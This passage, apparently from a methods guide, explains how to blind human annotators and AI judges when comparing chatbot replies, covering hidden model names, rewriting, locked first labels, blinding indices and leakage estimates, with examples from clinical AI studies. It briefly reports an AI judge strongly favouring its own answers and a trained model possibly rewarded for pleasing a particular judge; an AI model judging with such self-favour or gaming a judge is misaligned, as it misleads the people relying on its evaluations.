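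Custody was weaker at an earlier stage, when OpenEvidence itself emailed the physicians and collected the data. Its tool came first on all five measures. The researchers, who don't work for the company, had agreed the collection plan with it and published the questions, answers and ratings. It would still have been better for someone with no product in the comparison to handle the emails and data collection.

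### Random codes, separate orders and hidden pairs

The replies should have random codes, because a code such as "A-017" gives away the model. Each annotator should also get the replies in a different random order. Otherwise everyone reaches the same replies when they are tired or just after the same shocking example.

The psychiatric-intake study blinded its evaluators more than most studies do. The psychiatrists who scored the transcripts did not know the hypothesis, which condition a transcript belonged to, which model had conducted the interview, or that the transcripts came in pairs. In each pair, the trained model and its untrained version had interviewed the same patient, played by another psychiatrist. No evaluator scored both interviews in a pair, because someone who read both could compare them directly and would soon see how the two systems differ.

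Evaluators in one study knew only that it compared "two conversational clinical AI systems for psychiatric encounters". Hiding the hypothesis helps even when other blinding fails, because an annotator who notices two kinds of transcript still hasn't been told which kind the researchers hope will do better.

The transcripts differed noticeably in length, with a median of 60 turns per interview for the trained model and eight for the untrained one. Schmidgall and colleagues put all transcripts into one layout and removed turn counts, but they couldn't hide the length without cutting the interviews. So they checked whether the trained model's advantage was larger where the difference in length was larger. The correlation was weak (0.18, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.43).

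That is only partly reassuring. If the psychiatrists recognised the trained model by its long interviews and favoured it, their preference may have been about as strong at 40 turns as at 80, in which case it would not show up in the correlation. But a thorough interview is also a better intake, so length was part of what they had to judge.

### How the AMIE study removed cues

Some studies change the text itself to hide its source. AMIE is a Google chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it with 100 patients about to see a doctor at a Boston clinic. For the 98 who kept their appointment, the researchers compared AMIE's differential diagnosis (a ranked list of possible causes) and management plan with those of the patient's doctor.

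Eight physicians acted as evaluators, with three assigned to each patient. Some of the eight had also supervised AMIE's conversations, so the researchers gave them only patients whose conversations they had not watched. AMIE tended to list more diagnoses than the doctors, which could have revealed the source. The researchers therefore prepared the texts as follows:

1. They cut the two lists for each patient to the length of the shorter one.
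2. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite both plans in one template, with headings for diagnostic, treatment and follow-up steps. The prompt asked for exactly two steps under each heading, each 10 to 20 words long and phrased as a recommendation. It also asked for every plan to sound as though an AI had written it.
3. They checked 270 outputs by hand for changes in meaning.
4. They presented the results in random order and asked the evaluators to guess which came from AMIE.

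The evaluators were only partly blind. They made a guess in 84% of the 98 cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right. Counting withheld guesses as not correct, they guessed correctly in 59.18% of all cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.45% to 68.91%. If they had tossed a coin for each guess, they would have been right in about 42% of all cases, which is below the whole interval.

Blinding was much less effective in the diabetes study, which hid the authors' names but did not rewrite the text. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the specialists' 73, although the researchers had suggested that the specialists write 150 to 250. Raters identified the source correctly in 80.7% of ratings, counting "not sure" as incorrect, and in 87.5% of definite guesses. Rewriting probably explains some of the difference between the two studies, but it may not explain all of it, because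 they also used different texts and raters.

### What rewriting can destroy

The model that rewrote AMIE's and the doctors' plans had instructions that were hard to satisfy. It had to add and remove nothing, but also write exactly two steps under each heading. It couldn't easily do both when a plan had no treatment steps, or had five.

Brodeur and colleagues published a breakdown of the check for 30 patients. The checkers flagged three clinically significant changes in AMIE's rewritten outputs (one addition and two alterations) and none in the doctors'. With so few changes, the imbalance could be chance. But if rewriting damages one source's texts more than the other's, evaluators will blame or credit the source for a difference that the rewriting created.

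Cutting every list from seven items to three would also have removed the right answer for 15 of the 98 patients. AMIE's first seven suggestions included the eventual diagnosis for 88 patients, but its first three included it for only 73. The cut also meant that the evaluators judged a list AMIE had not given. It is still defensible, because a long list catches the right diagnosis partly by including many wrong ones.

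Rewriting replies to hide their source causes more problems for safety labels, which often depend on tone, length or hedging. Suppose a chatbot writes, "You could probably take one more, but I'd check with a pharmacist first." A model that has to phrase everything as a recommendation might turn this into "Take one more tablet and consult a pharmacist." The two versions contain much the same information, but the tentative suggestion has become an instruction, and an annotator could reasonably call only the second one harmful. Rewriting could also remove the contempt from an insulting reply, or the warmth from a reply to someone in distress, so that the annotator would be judging the rewriting model's manner instead of the original's.

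Deleting a cue can also remove evidence that annotators need. Feng and colleagues worried that citations would reveal the vendor, because AI systems differ in which sources they cite and how they present them. They randomly assigned about two thirds of the physicians to see answers without citations and the rest to see answers with them, and analysed the two groups separately. All answers had the same visual formatting. OpenEvidence did best in both groups, so the result did not depend on hiding the citations.

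Two of the five questions asked which answer had more authoritative sources and which was easier to verify. The main analysis used ratings from physicians who couldn't see the citations, and OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 39 percentage points, on the quality of sources. These physicians may have relied on guidelines named in the text, or on a general impression of authority. For those two questions, the ratings from physicians who saw the citations are more relevant, even though those physicians were less blinded.

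How much to change depends on the label:

- Rewriting is defensible when the label concerns facts that survive a paraphrase, such as whether a list contains the right diagnosis. Someone still has to check the rewritten texts from every source.
- Standardising only the layout is better when tone, length or hedging could affect the label, as it could for most safety labels. This means using the same font, headings and bullet points throughout and removing model names, but leaving every other word alone.
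- The text should stay exactly as the user saw it when the layout is part of what annotators judge, for instance whether a warning stands out or disappears into a long answer.

If a reply names its own model, the organiser can replace the name with a neutral phrase such as "this assistant". Covering the name with a black bar could give the model away if only one model tended to name itself. No method hides everything, and classifiers can sometimes identify a model even after its reply has been rewritten. If the organiser leaves the wording unchanged, annotators will recognise some sources, so the organiser should ask them to guess the source to see how often they can.

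In the example of the 400 replies, the organiser standardises the layout, replaces the models' names and changes nothing else.

### The first label and the second

Annotators now read each question and its reply, choose "harmful" or "acceptable", and record their confidence as high or low. Because they don't yet know the product, the instructions must specify what to assume, for instance that an ordinary adult asked the question. Otherwise some annotators will imagine that a pharmacist asked it and others that a child did.

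The software then locks the first label. The custodian reveals the product, and the same annotator gives a second label and a reason for it. This procedure follows sequential unmasking in forensic science, where examiners record their reading of the evidence before they see the suspect's sample.

Annotators should finish all their first labels before they learn anything about the source of any reply. If they learned the product after each label, they would soon recognise the pharmacists' tool by its writing style in later replies. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) illustrates a similar risk. Nine eye doctors recorded their own diagnoses and plans for a set of written cases, then revised them after reading AMIE's response, so the study could separate their initial views from their later ones. The same doctors also compared AMIE's answers with reference answers,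 without knowing who had written which. A doctor who had already read AMIE's reasoning about a patient might have recognised it in that comparison.

Annotators should be required to give a reason for each second label. In the diabetes study, raters flagged safety concerns 43 times for the chatbot and 45 times for the specialists. But explanations were optional, and raters wrote only 23, 20 of them about the chatbot. Anyone who read only the explanations would have thought that the chatbot caused nearly all the concerns.

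*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, required written reasons for labels such as "misaligned" and "borderline". Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that annotators may avoid choices that require writing when other choices don't. A fairer form would require one sentence whether the annotator changes or keeps the label.

The organiser keeps both labels and decides before the round starts which one to use for the main question. In the example, the organiser uses the second, because the rule concerns what is acceptable in a particular product. An organiser who waited to see the results could choose whichever total looked better.

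### Reading the changes

At first, annotators mark 120 of the 400 replies as harmful. After learning the product, they change 18 of those labels to "acceptable" and six others from "acceptable" to "harmful":

120 − 18 + 6 = 108

The total falls by only 12, or three percentage points, although the product changed 24 labels. The same net fall could have come from 12 changes or from 100. If 12 labels had changed in each direction, the total would have stayed the same, and an organiser who looked only at totals would have wrongly concluded that the product made no difference.

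The 24 individual changes also show whether annotators used the new information as the rule intended. The table gives two ways the same changes could be split between the models, assuming each model started with 60 replies marked harmful.

| | Changes follow the product | Changes follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: changed to acceptable | 9 | 2 |
| Model A: changed to harmful | 3 | 6 |
| Model A: harmful at the end | 54 | 64 |
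| Model B: changed to acceptable | 9 | 16 |
| Model B: changed to harmful | 3 | 0 |
| Model B: harmful at the end | 54 | 44 |
| Both models: harmful at the end | 108 | 108 |

Suppose that, in the middle column, all 18 replies that became acceptable came from the pharmacists' tool and all six that became harmful came from the public app. Both changes are in the direction the rule requires, and the two models remain tied.

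The right-hand column would suggest bias. The models were level when annotators knew less, but are ten percentage points apart after the reveal. Each model supplied both products equally, so the product alone doesn't explain why Model B gained so much. Perhaps the product description was detailed enough for annotators to recognise the developer.

The changes could also have an innocent explanation. Model B might write more technical answers, which are fine for pharmacists but unsuitable for anybody else. The custodian can test this by sorting the changes by product as well as by model. If annotators excused Model B's replies in the public app, where the rule gives them no reason to be more lenient, bias becomes much more likely. It would also suggest bias if annotators gave reasons that mention the company and not the reply, or reversed labels they had given with high confidence. A second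 annotator who knows neither earlier label could review those reversals.

Some labels would change even if annotators learned nothing new, because people are inconsistent. To find out how many, the organiser can ask annotators to label a random set of replies again without revealing the product. If they also change 6% of those labels, the changes in the main group (24 of 400, or 6%) may have nothing to do with the product. The custodian should also look for replies whose labels should have changed under the rule but did not, since annotators can ignore relevant information as well as misuse it.

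### When the judge is a model

If the judge is an AI, the organiser has to remove from its prompt the same fields they would hide from a human annotator. These include model names, earlier scores and less obvious cues such as file names. From a file name like "jailbreak_tests", the judge can infer that the prompts came from adversarial testers.

If the judge compares two replies, it should see each pair in both orders, because it may favour whichever comes first. If it prefers a different reply when the order changes, the result is best treated as a tie. The labelling should use no model names, so any test that swaps the names should be separate.

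An AI judge can label a reply in two separate conversations, one that states the product and one that doesn't, so neither label can influence the other. If it gave both labels in the same conversation, it could see its first answer when giving the second and might defend it.

Removing names does not stop a model from preferring its own writing. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same unnamed, shuffled pairs that the physicians had judged. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially for accuracy and clinical usefulness, although the physicians had ranked them last on all five measures. Its rankings had an average correlation of −0.2 with the physicians', where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-5.5 may have recognised its own style, or it may apply the same standards when it judges as when it writes, in which case blinding could not help.

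Using a judge model from another developer is a sensible check. In the psychiatric-intake study, the trained model beat its untrained version by 0.270 points on a scale from 0 to 1 when a Gemini model judged simulated interviews, and by 0.165 when an OpenAI model did. The drop may reflect favouritism, since the models that conducted the interviews were also from the Gemini family, but it could also have arisen because training rewarded the model for high scores from a Gemini judge. Pooling several judges doesn't guarantee agreement with human experts. When Feng and colleagues combined their three judges, the average correlation with the physicians was still about zero (−0.067).

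### What to keep on a small budget

The most useful parts of the procedure take little effort. A small team can write the rule down, hide the models' names and the hypothesis, and lock the first labels. A short script can assign the codes and orders and save the key in a file that nobody opens until the labels are final. Asking annotators to guess the source after they finish labelling also takes little time. Rewriting is the first step to drop, since it needs careful checking and may damage the text.

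The second label can be limited to a random sample. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study took a median of 127 seconds per comparison. At that pace, one label for each of 400 replies would take about 14 hours, and a second label for 40 of them would add less than an hour and a half. If 6% of labels changed, the sample would contain two or three changes. A sample of 40 is large enough to reveal a large problem, but far too small to distinguish the two patterns in the table.

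Rechecking only the human labels that models disagree with is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it can bias the labels towards the models, because nobody rechecks the cases in which the humans and the models made the same mistake. *CRADLE Bench* selected 131 of its 600 test cases this way, using GPT and Claude models, and a psychologist decided whether to keep or revise each human label. A team that corrects errors this way should also recheck a random sample of the cases on which the humans and the models agreed.

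## How can leakage be measured, and how much does it matter?

The organiser of the 400-reply comparison has removed the models' names, but annotators may still recognise the models from their writing. To measure this leakage, the organiser has to separate how well a good classifier can identify a reply's source, what annotators believe about the source, and how much those beliefs change their labels. Annotators may not notice the source even if it is clear from the text, and they may recognise a model without treating it any differently.

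### What a classifier can infer

Researchers measure how much a text reveals about its source by training a classifier to identify the model that wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 replies from each of five chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their classifier identified the right chatbot for more than 97% of replies that were not in its training data, compared with 20% for random guessing.

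They then removed parts of the replies to see which parts carried the signature. With only the layout left (headings, bullet points, bold type and so on), the classifier was still right 73.1% of the time. That is a good reason to standardise layout, which is also a cue that people can easily see. But with only the words left, the classifier was right 95.1% of the time, and shuffling those words into random order lowered this only to 88.9%. Standardising layout would therefore leave much of the signature in place, because it is in the choice of words.

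In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) studied texts about financial risk by seven models and found that rewriting can hide more about which model wrote a text. The table shows how often each study's classifier identified the right model.

| Change to the text | Sun and colleagues (chance: 20%) | Armstrong (chance: 14.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| Translation | 91.8% | 96.7% |
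| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 53.1% |
| Summary | 58.1% | – |
| Imitation of another style | – | 29.0% |

The two columns aren't comparable because Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text, while the classifier in Armstrong's column was trained only on originals. When Armstrong added examples of the rewriting to the training data, accuracy on rewritten texts rose to between 99.3% and 99.8%. Paraphrasing therefore seems to change a model's signature more than it erases it, and a classifier fails if it hasn't been trained on the changed version.

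Annotators are probably more like the classifier that saw only originals. They may know how ChatGPT usually writes, but nobody tells them whether their guesses about rewritten replies are correct, so they have little chance to learn. They could still notice that the replies fall into two kinds without knowing which model wrote which.

A classifier could still tell human from AI text almost perfectly, whichever of Armstrong's rewriting methods was used. But Armstrong rewrote only the AI texts and compared them with unedited extracts from company filings. The AMIE study rewrote both the doctors' plans and the chatbot's in the same way, so Armstrong's result doesn't show how well that approach would hide the source from a classifier.

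Classifiers also go out of date. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), two methods of identifying a text's source became less accurate as the models differed more from the versions used in training. An organiser who checks new models' replies with last year's classifier could get a low score and wrongly conclude that the replies reveal little about their source.

Researchers have also shown that models can be identified on a leaderboard where visitors vote on replies without seeing the models' names.

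A simpler check is to look only for explicit giveaways. *HexEval* (2026), a system for assessing scholars, removes identifying details from their papers before a model evaluates them. In a sample of 100 papers converted to plain text, an AI detector found such details in 53%. It still found them in 52% after deletion of text that matched fixed patterns, but in none after a language model cleaned the papers. The cleaned papers could still reveal who wrote them through their methods, datasets or style. Like the fixed patterns, a simple search for model names may miss many of the giveaways in a set of chatbot replies.

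### What an AI judge can infer

Some models can now identify a text's source without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. The AI-written texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies.

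Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They did much worse on texts by the other eight companies' models, where Fable 5.2 scored highest at 35%. Some of those models write like better-known ones, and all three attributed nearly all of the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. They almost never named the exact version of a model released in 2026.

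Removing names therefore can't guarantee that an AI judge is blind to the source, especially when it compares models from those three companies. But because Desai and colleagues asked the models to identify the author, their results don't show whether a judge infers the source when asked only to label a reply, or whether the inference would change the label. If it did, a judge that mistook a Kimi K3 reply for Claude's might rate it higher or lower because of Claude's reputation.

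Models can recognise human authors too. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 peer reviews that had never been public, and the username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. Deleting usernames from posts before a model checks them for hate speech therefore may not make the authors anonymous to the model.

The software around a model can also leak information. In an early run, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, quoted the account holder's email address when it named that person as the author of a text. Desai and colleagues ran most of their tests through a plain programming interface to keep account details out of the prompt.

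### Scoring annotators' guesses

An organiser can ask human annotators to guess each text's source. The percentage of correct guesses is hard to interpret, because people may favour one answer whatever they read. Medical researchers have developed several blinding indices, which are statistics computed from such guesses.

The Bang index, introduced in 2004, gives a separate score for each group:

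Bang index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all answers

It runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right. Random guessing with no preference for either answer gives about 0.

Suppose annotators read 100 texts by an AI and 100 by people. (The numbers are invented.)

| True source | Guessed "AI" | Guessed "human" | Unsure | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 20 | 20 | (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.40 |
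| Human | 45 | 35 | 20 | (35 − 45) ÷ 100 = −0.10 |

The first score overstates the leak because annotators tended to answer "AI" whatever the source. The same habit made the second score negative, which could be misread as a sign that the human texts slightly misled them. Of the 160 definite guesses, 105 were "AI". Annotators with this habit and no ability to tell the sources apart would guess "AI" for 52.5 texts in each group and "human" for 27.5, giving a Bang index of 0.25 for the AI texts and −0.25 for the human ones. Both actual scores are 0.15 higher, so 0.15 of the 0.40 reflects some ability to recognise the source, and the other 0.25 comes from the habit of answering "AI".

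One group's score can be misleading on its own. In an acupuncture trial described in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025), all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, which gives that group a perfect score of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who had sham acupuncture also believed it was real. Most patients in both groups were confident that they had received the real treatment.

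Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, argue that blinding works if both groups have the same beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. Their Simple index compares the groups directly:

Simple index = share of AI texts guessed "AI" − share of human texts guessed "AI"

They prefer not to offer "unsure" as an answer, but if the data include it, they suggest splitting those answers equally between the two guesses. In the example, this gives 70% − 55%, or 0.15, the same as before. Dropping the unsure answers instead gives 75% − 56%, or 0.19.

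The older James index, from 1996, produces a single score from 0 to 1. With its usual weights, the formula is:

James index = [1 + U + (1 − U) × K] ÷ 2

U is the share of unsure answers. K is the number of wrong guesses minus the number expected by chance, divided by the number expected by chance. In the example, U is 0.2. Annotators made 65 wrong guesses, and annotators with the same guessing habits but no ability to tell the sources apart would have made 80, so K is −15 ÷ 80, or −0.1875. The index is therefore 0.525. By convention, 0.5 indicates random guessing, and researchers often treat anything higher as successful blinding.

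The three indices can give very different results. The first four rows below are hypothetical cases from Petroff and colleagues in which both groups have the same pattern of answers.

| Answers | James | Bang, by group | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half right, half wrong | 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Half right, half unsure | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15% right, 85% unsure | 0.85 | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.15 |
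| All wrong | 1.00 | −1 and −1 | −1 |
| The example above | 0.53 | 0.40 and −0.10 | 0.15 |

The James index gives the same score to people who guess at random and to people who are right whenever they offer a guess. It also treats unsure answers as evidence of successful blinding, though the number of such answers depends heavily on how the question is asked. In one heart trial, 29% of patients at one site and 72% at another said they didn't know which treatment they had received. An organiser could raise the James index by telling annotators to guess only when they feel certain. Dropping unsure answers would make leakage look greater on the Simple index, which would jump from 0.15 to 1 in the third row. Requiring every annotator to guess and asking separately how confident they are would avoid both problems.

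The same kind of disagreement appeared in a real study with AI, in which cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a sonographer, who operates an ultrasound scanner, had made an initial interpretation. According to Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, the James index was 0.68, which looks like successful blinding, but more than 40% of the answers were "don't know", which raised the index. The Bang indices were 0.07 and 0.09, and the Simple index was 0.14, so the cardiologists could tell the difference slightly better than chance.

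The Simple index is the most useful of the three for comparing two sources, though it has no agreed cut-off. It also needs a lot of data. With 100 texts in each group, a score of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval from just above 0 to nearly 0.3. The interval would be wider if a few annotators had made all the guesses, because one person's guesses tend to resemble each other.

### When most guesses are wrong

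A low score can also indicate failed blinding. CaBot is an AI system that writes diagnostic discussions like those that expert physicians publish in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) gave five physicians the AI's discussion and the expert's for each of 31 cases. The physicians identified the source correctly for only 16 of the 62 texts, or 26% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%).

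The physicians identified the source correctly only 26% of the time. If they could not distinguish CaBot's discussions from the experts', as Buckley and colleagues concluded, they should have been right about half the time. They must have noticed some real difference between the texts and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. One physician found "human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the expert's. The physicians' answers within a pair weren't independent, but 26% would still be well below chance if each pair counted as a single answer.

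The Simple index for this study is about −0.47. The James index would be about 0.74 if the mistakes were evenly divided between the two sources, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that blinding had succeeded.

Mistaken beliefs about the source can bias a comparison as much as correct ones. Without knowing the sources, the physicians rated CaBot above the experts on all four measures of quality. If they tended to favour work they believed to be human, mistaking CaBot's discussions for human work would have raised its ratings. But they may instead have concluded that a human wrote the discussions because they thought they were better.

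### Do guesses follow liking?

In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants read justifications for moral and everyday choices, written either by people or by one of two models from the GPT-3.5 family. They earned a small bonus for each source they identified correctly. They were right 64% of the time when the AI texts came from the older model and 71% when they came from the newer one. Both models are several generations old, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots.

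Participants seem to have relied partly on length, typing errors and use of the first person. When the researchers had another model shorten the older model's texts and add typing errors, people detected them less often, but still more often than chance. They continued to treat typing errors as a sign of a human author even though errors were now about equally common in both kinds of text.

Garcia and colleagues found that participants agreed less with judgments they believed an AI had made, whoever had actually made them. Yet in the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, participants agreed more with the AI's answers than with people's. Both findings can be true because participants often attributed AI answers they liked to a human. The researchers describe the first finding as a bias against AI, but participants guessed the source themselves, so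 some may have disagreed with an answer first and then attributed it to an AI.

In a much larger dataset on art, over 11,000 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI, and then named a favourite. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how human the picture looked to everybody and how often each person answered "human". The link between liking and guessing was about equally strong for favourites that an AI had made.

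Asking people to rate a text before they guess its source doesn't show whether the rating influenced the guess or a suspicion about the source influenced the rating. In a poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, 230 people rated each poem and then guessed its source. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance of a "human" guess, although the AI's poems had higher ratings on average. But a reader can suspect an AI from the first line and mark the poem down before anyone asks about its source. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to change either what people believe about the source or how much they like the text.

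### When to ask, and whether to ask at all

Medical researchers have debated when to ask patients to guess their treatment, because patients may infer it from how well they are doing. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomising the timing. The women in these trials were trying to conceive and had either a light scratching of the womb lining or a sham procedure. Some guessed soon afterwards, and the others about three months later, when they knew whether they were pregnant.

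Overall, 161 of the 278 women (58%) guessed correctly, and the timing made little difference. Pain gave many of them a clue, since it averaged 4.5 out of 10 for the real procedure and 1.4 for the sham.

However, the women who guessed late seem to have taken pregnancy as a sign of treatment, much as people took a picture they loved as a sign of a human artist. In the group that had the real procedure, all nine women who conceived guessed that they had received it, compared with 29 of the 57 who did not conceive. In the sham group, five of the eight who conceived thought they had received the real procedure, compared with 15 of the other 62. These numbers are small. Pregnancy was a misleading sign, because scratching had no detectable effect on the chance of conceiving.

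The leading reporting standard for randomised trials doesn't require tests of blinding. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is mainly because patients and staff often know the outcome by the time they guess which treatment was given. A correct guess may therefore show that they judged the treatment's effect accurately, not that blinding failed. The guidance asks researchers who do test blinding to report the results in full, along with their limits. It also asks for any known lapses in blinding to be reported and notes that checks before a trial can help prevent them. Petroff and colleagues, by contrast, consider it important to check whether blinding worked and regret that most trials don't. They recommend asking for guesses before the treatment's effects can influence the answers, but late enough for a leak to have occurred.

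The objection in CONSORT is strongest when researchers use guesses to declare that blinding passed or failed, and weaker when they treat guesses as a rough measure of belief and ask how much those beliefs could have changed the results. Annotators don't see a later outcome such as a pregnancy, but their opinion of a reply can similarly influence their guess.

Annotators who guess the source before labelling may start to look for signs of it in every reply, which could affect their labels. The main group should therefore guess only after finishing all its labels. Because those labels may influence the guesses, a small separate group can guess without labelling anything, preferably in a pilot, while there is still time to remove obvious cues. If the two groups' guesses differ a lot, labelling has probably influenced the main group's.

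### From beliefs to labels

To estimate how many percentage points of a difference between two sources come from annotators' beliefs about the source, an organiser needs both a blinding index and the source-label effect for the same task. The organiser can measure that effect by having a separate group of annotators judge a random sample of the texts under randomly assigned "AI" and "human" labels. This group's answers should be kept out of the main results. Some of the labels will be false, so the organiser should explain this to the annotators afterwards.

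Suppose these annotators mark texts as harmful 12 percentage points more often under "AI" than under "human". In the blinded group, annotators believe that an AI wrote 60% of the AI texts and 45% of the human ones, as in the earlier example. If a belief has the same effect as a printed label, it adds the following to the rate at which they mark each group harmful:

- AI texts: 0.60 × 12 = 7.2 points
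- Human texts: 0.45 × 12 = 5.4 points

The difference between these is the contamination, meaning the part of the gap between the two sources that comes from beliefs about the source:

contamination = source-label effect × difference in belief

12 × (0.60 − 0.45) = 1.8 percentage points

The unsure answers don't affect this result, because both groups had the same number. The difference in belief, 0.15, is the same as the Simple index. The habit of answering "AI" cancels out here too, because it raises both groups' rates equally. But it would still make an organiser's estimate of the share of AI texts that are harmful several points too high.

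If every text had been labeled with its true source, annotators would have believed that all of the AI texts and none of the human ones came from AI, and the contamination would have been the full 12 points. Imperfect blinding therefore removed 85% of the bias in this example. The remaining 1.8 points would hardly change a 10-point gap between the sources, but they could account for nearly all of a 2-point gap.

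With 100 texts in each group, the difference in belief could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.3. Even if the 12-point effect were exact, the contamination could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to about 3.5 points. Collecting more guesses would do the most to narrow that range.

Under the same formula, a 12-point effect and CaBot's Simple index of −0.47 would mean that mistaken beliefs caused a contamination of −5.6 points, about three times as large as in the example and in the opposite direction.

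### When the estimate fails

The formula assumes that suspecting a source changes an annotator's label as much as being told it. Suspicion may have less influence, as Fox suggested about reviewers at *Functional Ecology* who thought they recognised an author, and if so, 1.8 points is too high. In the poetry data, people who guessed the source rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI-written, while telling people the source made a difference of 0.81 points. The similarity is weak evidence that suspicion matters as much as being told, because the first figure also includes people who liked a poem and therefore guessed that a human had written it.

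The estimate will also be too high if annotators first decide that a reply is harmful and then infer from that that an AI wrote it. Suppose the AI's texts really are more harmful but have no recognisable style. Annotators who associate harm with AI would guess "AI" more often for those texts, and the formula would indicate contamination even though beliefs about who wrote the texts hadn't changed any labels.

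Multiplying the two averages can understate the contamination. Suppose half of the annotators recognise the AI's style fairly well, so the difference in their beliefs is 0.30, and also react strongly to AI, with an effect of 24 points. The other half can't tell the sources apart and don't care about them. The averages are still 0.15 and 12 points, so the formula gives 1.8 points, but the actual contamination is 7.2 points in the first half and zero in the second, or 3.6 points overall. The same can happen with texts if annotators recognise the source mainly in borderline cases, where a small prejudice is enough to change the label. An organiser with enough data can check by calculating the contamination separately for different annotators and kinds of text.

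Comparing several models takes a longer calculation because an annotator may mistake one model for any of the others. The organiser has to estimate how much each model's name affects judgments and how often annotators suspect each model of being the source.

An AI judge that can recognise a text by Claude may discount a false label attributing it to OpenAI. The experiment with random labels would then understate how much the judge's own correct inference about the source affects its ratings. For the companies that Desai and colleagues' best models identified almost perfectly, the cautious assumption is that hiding the names removes none of the bias.

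Finally, the formula covers only the influence of beliefs about the source. An annotator's dislike of a chatty tone, for instance, would not appear in the guesses or in the contamination estimate.
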